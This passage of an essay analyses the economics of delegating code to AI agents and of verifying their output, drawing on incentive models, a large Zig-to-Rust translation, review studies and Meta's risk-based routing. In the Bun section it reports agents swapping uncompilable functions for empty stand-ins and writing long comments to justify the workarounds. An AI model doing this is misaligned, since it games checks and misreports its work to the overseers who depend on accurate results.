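Another view starts from the scarcity of expertise. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which people and AI systems solve problems in teams. Each worker has knowledge *z*, between 0 and 1, and gets a problem whose difficulty is a random number in the same range. The worker solves the problem if *z* exceeds its difficulty. Otherwise the worker asks a manager for help, which takes a fraction *h* of the manager's time, and the manager solves the problem if her knowledge *m* exceeds the difficulty.

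Workers who solve a share *z* of their problems alone need help with the remaining 1 − *z*. If each request takes a share *h* of a manager's time, she can support *n* = 1 / [*h*(1 − *z*)] workers. When *h* is a tenth, she can support 20 workers who solve half their problems alone, or 50 who solve 80% alone.

The team solves a share *m* of its problems, so it produces *n* × *m*. If a company replaces the manager with someone whose knowledge is 0.1 higher, the team of 20 produces two more units and the team of 50 five more. So the best managers are worth most when they lead the best workers. Ide and Talamàs find that when firms use AI as a worker, the AI is the most knowledgeable worker in the economy, so the most knowledgeable people supervise it. For software, this suggests that senior engineers should spend less time writing code and more time supervising agents.

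In the model, firms can also use AI as a manager, which helps the least knowledgeable workers. The marketing employee who asks an AI system about code she can't read is in roughly their position.

However, Ide and Talamàs assume that a worker can tell when it has failed to solve a problem. The agent that wrote the refund code couldn't tell, so it had no reason to ask for help. If the manager had to examine every result, and each took a tenth of her time, she could supervise only ten agents, however capable they were. To supervise 50, she needs a way to find the bad results without reading everything herself.

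### One engineer and a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes supervision on this scale. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, he had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Over 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, loops in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed and corrected it, with around 64 agents working at a time. The change he merged added just over a million lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to read more than 3,800 lines an hour, day and night. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source.

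Existing tests did much of the checking. Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they worked equally well on the new version. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests, and that he confirmed they were running. Osmani recommends such tests to developers who work alone, because a thorough set lets an agent rebuild a program in any language and check the result as it goes.

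The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory mistakes that Zig's accepts. At least two AI reviewers also examined each agent's work. They saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled but would have released the same piece of memory twice.

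Sumner mostly worked on the process. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the decisions as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Later he compared samples of old and new code and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When some functions wouldn't compile, the agents started replacing them with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to defend the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Giving one new instruction took much less work than hunting for every stand-in. This also suggests that a customer can sometimes correct a repeated fault without waiting for the tool provider.

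Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke afterward, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in development but failed in the released version. Someone comparing the original and the translation line by line could easily miss that. Another regression put a stray "r" after package names in a menu. Any user could see that at a glance, so paying an expert to search for it would have made little sense.

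The 19 regressions are only the ones somebody noticed, but people have had a chance to notice them. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of that version in his own installation.

The computing for this would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the job by hand. Neither figure includes the years of work spent on the tests.

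The case supports Ide and Talamàs in one respect, since few people could know more about Bun than the man who created it. But he could supervise so many agents because the tests and the compiler caught many of their failures. There was also very little room for error about what the code should do, because the new Bun was supposed to do what the old one did. The agent that wrote the refund code had no old version to match and no existing refund tests to pass.

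### What reviewers find after the tests pass

Automated tests can miss problems that a project's maintainers would catch. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and grades their solutions with automated tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

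METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Without this adjustment, the gap would have been about 35 points.

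Some of the rejected changes had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards, which fits the idea that reviewers are well placed to judge how code fits the codebase. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The Decoder emphasises these functional failures in its report, and they are a reason not to rely on tests alone to catch broken behaviour. But the maintainers had no CI, which in a real project might have caught some of the breakages first. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI's changes look better than they were.

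The results may not apply to today's agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The problems were also small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, may be more informative. Cognition published it in June to measure whether maintainers would merge a change, and more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing its tasks and the standards for judging the answers (AI Beat, 2026).

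METR's maintainers found errors that the tests had missed, but someone else might have found them with less effort. METR thinks better prompting could probably resolve many of the problems with quality and project standards. If so, a maintainer could write down a rule once instead of enforcing it in every review, much as Sumner did with his translation guide. The ticket company could tell its agents to use the existing function for converting show times. The developer's agent could then check for that error with almost no effort, and the reviewer could spend her time on problems that no written rule covers.

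## Why people who delegate code to AI may check too little

The developer can find a time-zone error more easily than the reviewer can, but she may have little reason to look for it because most of the loss from a wrongly refused refund falls on other people.

On the earlier figures, her half-hour check cuts the chance of a $2,000 error from 20% to 10%, which saves the company $200 on average. Suppose the half-hour costs her the equivalent of $50, because it is tedious and her manager gives her credit for finished features. If an error would cost her a tenth of what it costs the company, mostly in repairs and embarrassment, the check saves her only $20 on average, so she skips it. She would have to bear at least a quarter of the loss for the check to be worthwhile to her.

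Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes too little care because others bear part of the loss and can't easily observe her effort. A person who delegates code to AI may check too little for this reason even if she isn't lazy and doesn't overestimate the AI's reliability.

### One worker's choice

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses the probability *d* that she hands a task to AI and the effort *s*, from 0 to 1, that she puts into checking the AI's output. Her employer can't choose either for her.

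She can succeed in three ways. She can do the task properly by hand, the AI can get it right, or the AI can get it wrong and she can detect the error and redo the work correctly. If *H* is her chance of success by hand, *A* is the AI's chance, and *F* is the share of AI errors she detects, then

success = (1 − *d*)*H* + *dA* + *d*(1 − *A*)*FH*.

Her expected cost is

cost = (1 − *d*)*C* + *d*[*R* + *V* + (1 − *A*)*FC*],

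where *C* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *R* is the cost of running the AI, and *V* is the cost of checking. *C* appears twice because she has to do the task by hand after all if she detects an error.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears only 30% of her costs. Running the AI costs nothing, and checking costs her one unit per unit of effort. Doing the task by hand costs 5 × (1 − efficiency), or 2.5 for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5. With checking ability *a* and effort *s*, she detects a share *F* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*as*) of the AI's errors, so she detects fewer additional errors with each extra unit of effort.

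These are the results for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5:

| What she does | Success rate | Value to her | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates and checks nothing | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks at full effort, ability 0.15 | 71% | 2.75 | 6.11 |
| Delegates and checks at effort 0.68, ability 1 | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

A worker with an ability of 0.15 does best for herself by delegating everything and checking nothing, which leaves the employer 1.85 worse off than if she wrote the code by hand. At full effort she would detect 23% of the AI's errors, but her first bit of checking returns only 0.84 to her for each unit it costs. The same effort would return 1.97 to the employer and cost it 0.3.

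A worker with an ability of 1 also delegates, but it is in her interest to check the AI's work with an effort of about 0.68. She detects 58% of its errors, and both she and her employer are better off than if she had done the work by hand.

The difference depends on incentives as well as skill. If success were worth only 5 more than failure to the skilled worker, instead of 14, she would check nothing either. An employer who sees unchecked work therefore can't tell from that alone whether to offer training or change incentives.

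### Sudden changes in behaviour

In the model, a small difference between two workers can lead to very different behaviour. For example, suppose two workers are poor checkers, both with an ability of 0.15. One has an efficiency of 0.73, finds it slightly better to work by hand, and is worth about 7.1 to the employer. The other has an efficiency of 0.71, finds it slightly better to delegate, and is worth 4.9. The jump occurs because a worker's payoff changes in proportion to how much she delegates, so if delegating one task is worth it, delegating all of them is too.

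How hard she checks can change more gradually. At an efficiency of 0.5, she starts checking when her ability passes about 0.18, and her effort increases smoothly from there. The employer does as well as with hand work only when her ability reaches about 0.37. Between those two points, she checks too little to make up for the AI's lower success rate.

Becoming slightly better at checking can make a worker less valuable to her employer. At an efficiency of 0.75, a worker with a checking ability of 0.24 does the task by hand and is worth about 7.1. If her ability rises to 0.26, she starts delegating and checking because that now suits her better. Her value falls to about 6.3 because she still doesn't check well enough for delegation to benefit her employer.

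A better AI can have the same effect. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8 works by hand and is worth 7.2. At 70%, she delegates without checking, and her value drops to 6.2. The harm disappears once the AI succeeds about 74% of the time. So a company that upgrades its coding agent might get worse results for a while, even though the new agent makes fewer mistakes.

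### How far to trust the model

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so we can't use the sizes of the jumps to estimate effects in real software teams. They also assumed that the AI succeeds less often than the worker, which may no longer be true of many coding tasks. If the AI succeeded 85% of the time, unchecked delegation would be better than working by hand for both the worker and the employer, but the employer would still want more checking than the poor checker would choose to do.

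The model also leaves out false alarms, although a reviewer can waste an afternoon on correct code. It covers a single task, so it ignores the chance that errors this year lose the worker a promotion next year, and that she gets better at checking with practice. Both omissions matter in software. A developer who maintains her own code for years bears more of the loss from its errors than one who is about to change teams.

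Huang and colleagues also relax other assumptions. If delegation becomes more awkward as workers delegate more, they delegate some of the work and the sharp jump becomes gradual. If they can repair the AI's output without starting again, checking takes less effort, but the overall pattern stays the same. Workers who overestimate the AI check less. A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and an ability of 0.25 would do some checking if she knew that the AI succeeds 65% of the time, but none if she believed it succeeds 80% of the time.

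Huang and colleagues apply their model to real data only once, in radiology. They took one clinician from an existing dataset and counted a case as a success if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician succeeded 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, but took about a third less time with it. The model describes this kind of trade between accuracy and time, but the difference in accuracy amounts to two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not as a test of it.

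### When each checker relies on the other

In the model, only the worker checks. At the ticket company, the developer knows that a reviewer will examine the change after her, so she has less reason to check it herself.

Suppose an hour of the reviewer's time catches 60% of the errors in the code, whether or not the developer has already checked it. If the developer finds an error, there is a 60% chance that the reviewer would have found it anyway. The developer's check is therefore worth 60% less, or $80 instead of $200. The reviewer's hour likewise saves $240 if nobody else checks, but only $120 if the developer has already caught half of the errors. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the second check is worth even less.

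Both checks are still worth buying, since they cost $50 and $100. But suppose the developer and the reviewer each bear half of whatever loss remains, as well as the cost of their own checking:

| Who checks | Expected loss from errors | Developer bears | Reviewer bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $400 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| Developer only | $200 | $150 | $100 | $250 |
| Reviewer only | $160 | $80 | $180 | $260 |
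| Both | $80 | $90 | $140 | $230 |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the reviewer check the code, but each would rather leave the checking to the other. The developer also acts first. If the reviewer can see that she hasn't checked the code, the reviewer's best response is to check it, which leaves the developer $70 better off than if she had checked it herself. So she submits the code unchecked.

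The outcome can be worse if neither the developer nor the reviewer can tell what the other has done. In the one stable pattern where both sometimes skip the work, the developer checks a third of the time and the reviewer five times in six. The company's expected loss from errors is then about $167, compared with $160 if the reviewer were dependable and the developer never checked. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues more generally that adding people to a safeguard can make it less reliable, because each relies on the others to do the work.

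Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. How much each person contributes depends partly on whether reliability is determined by everyone's total effort or by the effort of the least careful person. Two people reading the same diff are closer to the first case, since one person's care can make up for the other's carelessness. A shared password is an example of the second, where one careless person is enough to cause a breach, so nobody can rely on a colleague to compensate.

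Dividing the loss differently won't solve the problem in the table, because the shares that the developer and the reviewer would need to bear add up to more than 100%. For the developer to check when she expects the reviewer to, she must bear at least 62.5% of the loss, because $50 is 62.5% of $80. The reviewer must bear at least about 83%, because $100 is about 83% of $120.

This is an example of the team problem in economics. In Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, only the team's total output is observable, and the members share exactly that output among themselves. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) argues that an outsider can help with the free-rider problem by running an incentive scheme in which the payments don't add up to the output. At the ticket company, the employer could promise both people a bonus only if no error surfaces. Each would then risk losing the full bonus, but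 the employer would have to pay two bonuses for every good change.

Real colleagues have other reasons to be careful. Many developers take pride in their work, and a reviewer who keeps receiving untested code will eventually complain. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, expects such shared norms to help with the wider problem, in which delegation that is sensible for each person lowers everyone's standards when many people do it.

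### What developers say they do

The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* gives some idea of how developers handle this. The researchers recruited people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 203 in the final sample, 124 came through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants could receive $6. Of the 583 original submissions, the researchers rejected 251 for finishing too quickly and others because they were duplicates, failed attention checks or, in a few cases, came from self-declared bots.

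From a list of practices, 63% said they compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the diff, but those figures don't show how thoroughly anyone checked. On a separate question, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. These answers seem inconsistent unless some respondents consider a review careful without reading every line.

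Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is close to the choice in the model, where a worker knowingly accepts some risk to save effort. Ability matters too, since 51% said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 59% also found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

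Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation was weak (about 0.21). One respondent complained that AI added more work than it removed and wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. The survey also covered permission requests, in which an agent asks to do something such as run a command or read a file. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of request without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

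These answers fit the theory but don't test it. The survey didn't measure what each developer would lose if an error got through, so it can't distinguish weak incentives from limited ability. It also covers only one period and leaves out anyone who had given up on agents. About 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States, and the researchers don't claim the sample represents developers in general. Finding out whether people now check each change less than they used to would require records from firms.

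### Paying for good results

The simplest remedy is a bonus for code that turns out to be right. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) explains why AI can make such a bonus more expensive.

In this model, a worker chooses between careful and merely acceptable work. The employer sees only whether the result is good, and pays a bonus if it is. Careful work always succeeds, while acceptable work succeeds with probability *q*, so a worker who takes less care still collects the bonus much of the time. To make care worthwhile, the bonus must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by (1 − *q*). The agency cost is the difference between this minimum bonus and the extra cost.

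Suppose a correct change is worth $2,000 and a faulty one is worth nothing. Without AI, acceptable work costs the developer $200 in effort and careful work costs $250. If acceptable work succeeds 80% of the time, the bonus must be at least $50 / 0.2, or $250, and the agency cost is $200. The company is willing to pay the bonus because it makes $1,750 from careful work and would make only $1,400 from acceptable work.

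AI then cuts the cost of acceptable work to $20 and the cost of careful work to $120. The gap between them grows from $50 to $100, so the bonus has to rise to $500. The company now earns $1,500 from careful work and $1,580 from acceptable work, for which it pays only $20, so it chooses acceptable work and tolerates the errors. It ends up $170 worse off than before AI, although careful work with AI would have created the most value.

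Banning the AI may not work. Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't detect such tools, and that a worker always gains from using one as long as her pay scheme stays the same.

The result depends on the developer's other job options. If she could get $400 of value from another job, the company would have to pay her $520 for careful work anyway, which is more than the $500 needed to keep her careful. It would then make $1,480 from careful work and $1,180 from acceptable work. Fahn and colleagues conclude that good alternatives protect careful jobs. An experienced engineer whom other companies want to hire may therefore be in less danger than a junior one.

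The model is about doing the work. The paper extends its logic to people who check AI output only in the conclusion, and doesn't test that extension on data. The model's main assumption is that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for careful work. This seems plausible for coding agents, which can produce a working draft in minutes but still leave someone to think through details such as time zones.

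A bonus looks even worse when checking is imperfect. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) studies whether workers will train AI copies of themselves, but its model includes a formula that applies here. The bonus must be at least the cost of the effort divided by how much the effort raises the chance of success. The developer's check costs her $50 and raises that chance from 80% to 90%, so the bonus must be at least $500. The company would pay it 90% of the time, so it would spend an average of $450 on a check that saves it $200. It could fund part of the bonus by cutting her salary, but then her income would depend heavily on luck.

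A small bonus may not lead a worker to check anything. In the example from Huang and colleagues, suppose the employer pays the worker with an ability of 0.15 and an efficiency of 0.5 a bonus of 1 out of its gain from each success. She still checks nothing, and the employer's value falls from 4.9 to 4.25. She would start checking only if the bonus exceeded about 2.

### Paying for checking and auditing a sample

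An employer who can observe the checking can pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues find that such a reward makes workers check more and shrinks the range in which delegation hurts the employer. With their reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, though, the same poor checker detects only about 2% of the AI's errors, and the employer's value rises only from 4.9 to 5.02. A reward of about 0.5 would get full effort from her and raise the value to 5.61. That is still well below the 6.75 from hand work, so she probably needs training more than a reward.

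Watching every developer check code is expensive, so a company might audit a sample. Suppose a senior engineer examines one change in ten, at $100 each, to find out whether the developer tested it. That adds $10 to the average cost of a change. Skipping the check saves the developer $50 and costs her $20 in expected trouble, so she gains $30. If an audit always reveals a skipped check, a penalty of at least $300, such as losing part of her annual bonus, will stop her from skipping.

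The auditor has to look for evidence of checking, because errors alone are a poor guide to whether the developer checked. A developer who checks still leaves an error in 10% of changes, compared with 20% for one who doesn't. If the auditor only reviews the code again and catches 60% of errors, skipping the check raises the developer's chance of failing the audit by only six percentage points. The penalty would then have to be $5,000 to have the same effect, and developers who had checked would often have to pay it. Similarly, Holmstrom ties the value of monitoring to how informative it is.

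So the company needs records, such as the tests a developer ran and what she concluded from them. In the survey, only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did. Records can also mislead, because a developer who knows the auditor wants test results can have her agent produce pages of them without reading any. A five-minute conversation in which she explains how the refund deadline works would be harder to fake, although it would take both her time and the auditor's.

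### Making one person responsible

A company can also make one person responsible for a change. If the developer alone bears the loss in the earlier table, her check is worth $80 to her even when she expects the reviewer to check, so she does it. The reviewer then has no reason to check, and the total is $250. That is $20 more than if both checked, but far less than the $400 the company risks when each assumes the other has checked.

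In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) find that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. This is a reason to be wary of requiring four or five approvals for a risky change. Each extra approver might catch something, but also gives the others an excuse to check less carefully.

Responsibility burdens the person who accepts it. In the survey, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. If a developer could lose her job over a mistake, she may spend an afternoon checking a change to a button, or hide an error she finds after release. If the company makes her responsible for ten large changes a day, she won't have time to check them properly, however much she stands to lose.

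The company could instead make the developer responsible for whether the refund code does what the manager wanted, and the reviewer responsible for whether it fits the codebase. Neither could then count on the other to catch her errors, so both would have a reason to check. Someone would still have to decide who should have caught a bug that wasn't clearly either one's responsibility. The time-zone bug might be an example, since the developer didn't test a show in Los Angeles, but the reviewer was the one who knew how the database stores times.

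## How checking shifts onto reviewers inside a firm

Suppose the developer could save the reviewer most of the 25 minutes of background reading by spending ten minutes on a good description of the refund change. At $100 an hour, writing the description costs the company about $17 and saves it up to $42 of the reviewer's time. But the developer doesn't gain from writing it, because her manager counts finished features and gives her no credit for the time she saves someone else.

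Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on another without compensation. Here one employer pays both salaries, so it bears the whole cost and has the authority to insist on the description. But it has to notice the problem first, and it can't do that by counting finished features.

Developers often review each other's work, so the person who causes extra reading today may have to do some tomorrow. That makes the arrangement fairer, but changes can still cost the company more than they're worth. Suppose an agent can write a minor change for $5, the change is worth $80 to the company, and a colleague spends an hour, worth $100, reviewing it. The company loses $25. If ten developers each submit one such change and review one of the others, each gets credit for a change and loses an hour to reviewing, and the company loses $250.

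### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling its engineers' monthly merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the company's records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company didn't limit its engineers' use of AI tools, so it was a favourable place to try such a target.

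The researchers estimated AI's effect on output using a staggered difference-in-differences design, since developers started using AI in different months. They compared each developer's output before and after she started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This works if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without AI.

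Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching a gain of about 46% by April 2026 in the main estimate. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 14% and 18% over the period, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

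The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request. At the ticket company's rates, an hour of review would cost five times that. The bill for AI tools doesn't include reviewers' time.

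### Where the extra reviewing went

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The average developer's output also roughly doubled, which means the number of active developers must have risen to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The company therefore seems to have gained reviewers about as fast as developers, and the load per reviewer grew because each developer submitted more.

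The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a review with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so reviewers didn't respond by doing twice as much careful reviewing. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These are company-wide trends without a comparison group, so the difference-in-differences estimate doesn't cover them.

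Percentages alone hide how much reviewing people did in total. If we start with 100 pull requests and apply the growth in volume, we get roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

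People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

So only part of the developers' extra output became work for human reviewers. Human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose by a factor of about 1.6, while total load doubled. Automated reviewers handled the rest, so the company spent less on checking, but it and its customers bear the residual loss from whatever those reviewers miss.

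On public GitHub projects, human review seems to have become more common instead. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. Both trends could be real, since those projects started with little review of agents' work and the company started with a lot. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that some results reverse depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and that developer was the only person to examine 40% of the agent-written pull requests.

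### Slower reviews and a shorter queue

At the company with the doubling target, AI-written pull requests also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target came in, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end, and 22% longer in total. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

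The extra time may come from reviewers working out what the code is for, since it doesn't seem to come from authors repeatedly fixing bad code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Among those asked how things had changed since AI, 49% said it was now more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it was less common. However, the 20% figure is a correlation, because AI-written changes may be harder in ways that a line count doesn't capture.

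Delays across the whole company grew and then shrank, although reviewers hadn't caught up. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure had fallen by early 2026 because fewer pull requests were going through the slower process of getting written comments from human reviewers. Among those that did, the same measure rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

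### Did less human review do any harm?

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. After an AI-written pull request, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, and so was probably busier overall. The extra fixes therefore don't suggest a problem with the code.

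Much of the old review may have been unnecessary. Before the target, reviewers had approved half of all pull requests without writing anything. Perhaps the automated reviewers found most of the problems people used to find, and the company stopped paying for checks that cost more than they saved.

I find this only partly convincing, because the reviews the company cut were the ones with comments. Their share fell by almost half, while the share of silent approvals stayed at about half. Automated review may explain part of the fall, if it dealt with the small problems first and left people less to comment on.

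The other interpretation is that the harm isn't visible yet. Counts of reverts, like Google's rollbacks, miss errors that nobody has noticed or traced. They also miss errors that a developer repairs with a new change, which may be easier with a coding agent. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their old level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records of which bugs these were, so they can't tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or finally getting to old problems. They also sorted pull requests by title, and AI tools write titles that are easier to sort, so some of the growth may come from clearer titles.

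The follow-up test is also limited, because it covers two weeks at most and counts only fixes by the original author. If a buyer in Los Angeles complained about her refund after a month and another engineer fixed the time zone, the test would not count that fix. About 45% of pull requests had some kind of follow-up fix within a week, so a few more caused by poor review would be hard to detect.

Comment counts can understate human review, because a careful reviewer may write nothing, or overstate it, because some comments under a person's name may come from an AI. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of those asked how they used AI for review said they had it generate comments and then posted some of them. If that was also common at the company with the target, human scrutiny fell by more than the figures show.

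The data are good evidence against a sudden jump in serious, quickly noticed errors, but they provide little evidence about slower damage, including the loss of what people learn from review. Revert counts would not show that loss until something broke and nobody understood the code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that review now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee was reluctant to automate his reviews because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

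### Sending only risky changes to people

If an employer can't pay for a careful human review of every code change, it can choose which changes get one. Meta's RADAR system does this on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company built it. In one year, significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe roughly the same changes, each developer was sending reviewers about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the researchers don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

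RADAR first sends certain kinds of code, such as open-source code, directly to people. A machine-learning model then scores each remaining change for its risk of causing a production incident, a serious failure in the live product. If the score is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the code. The change goes to a person unless the AI reviewer rates its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher and finds no sign of danger.

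The threshold depends on where the change came from. By default, only the safest 5% of changes submitted by people qualify. Some of these can go out immediately and get a human review afterwards, and a stricter check is used to determine which need no human review. For automated sources with a clean record over 60 days, the safest half can qualify. Meta is therefore much more cautious about its developers' own submissions than readers might infer from the total of 535,000 automated reviews.

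Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so an hour spent reviewing it would be worth far more. But 40% of the incidents would still come from unflagged changes.

Even a cruder model could help the ticket company. Its agents produce 60 changes a week, 12 of which contain a serious error, and its reviewers have time to check 20. If they choose at random, they will on average see four of the errors and catch 2.4, which saves $4,800. If a risk score places eight of the errors in the 20 changes it ranks riskiest, the reviewers will on average catch 4.8 in the same 20 hours, which saves $9,600.

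At Meta, changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that gap, like the gap in reversals, probably exists because RADAR selects safer changes. Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that experts examined the incidents individually and, if I read the terse wording correctly, concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This evidence is more relevant than the incident rate, but it relies on Meta's own judgement in hindsight.

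Meta also relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and they report incidents and reverts for the whole rollout together, so readers can't compare results before and after the threshold was relaxed.

They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% cut would already bring the time to zero. Houck takes it to mean 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%. Either way, the same selection probably explains some of the difference.

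The danger is that the system will rate a risky change as safe. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes this kind of routing, recommends checking the routing decisions too. A company could do this by sending a random sample of "safe" changes to reviewers anyway. This would also help settle whether the old reviews were necessary, because it would show what reviewers find in changes that would otherwise skip human review.

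A small company would get its answer slowly. If the ticket company sampled two of its 40 lower-risk changes each week, it would spend $200 a week and find a serious error about once every eight weeks. Meta, which has run as many as 25,000 changes through RADAR in a day, could get the same answer much faster.

### Limiting how many changes can wait

Routing makes better use of reviewers' hours, but developers still have no reason to submit less. An employer could limit how many changes each developer may have open at once.

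In a steady queue, the average time a change spends open equals the number of open changes divided by the number reviewers finish per week. If reviewers finish 20 a week and 60 are open, a change takes three weeks on average. If per-developer limits keep the total at 20, it takes one week. Reviewers still finish 20 a week, so the company doesn't get more reviewed code. But a developer who has reached her limit can't submit anything else until one of her changes clears, so she has a reason to make them easy to review. She can write descriptions, split off unrelated parts or answer questions the same day. She might also review a colleague's change while she waits.

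She could get around the limit by combining three changes into one very large pull request, so the company would probably need to limit the size of pull requests as well. It would also need an exception for urgent repairs.

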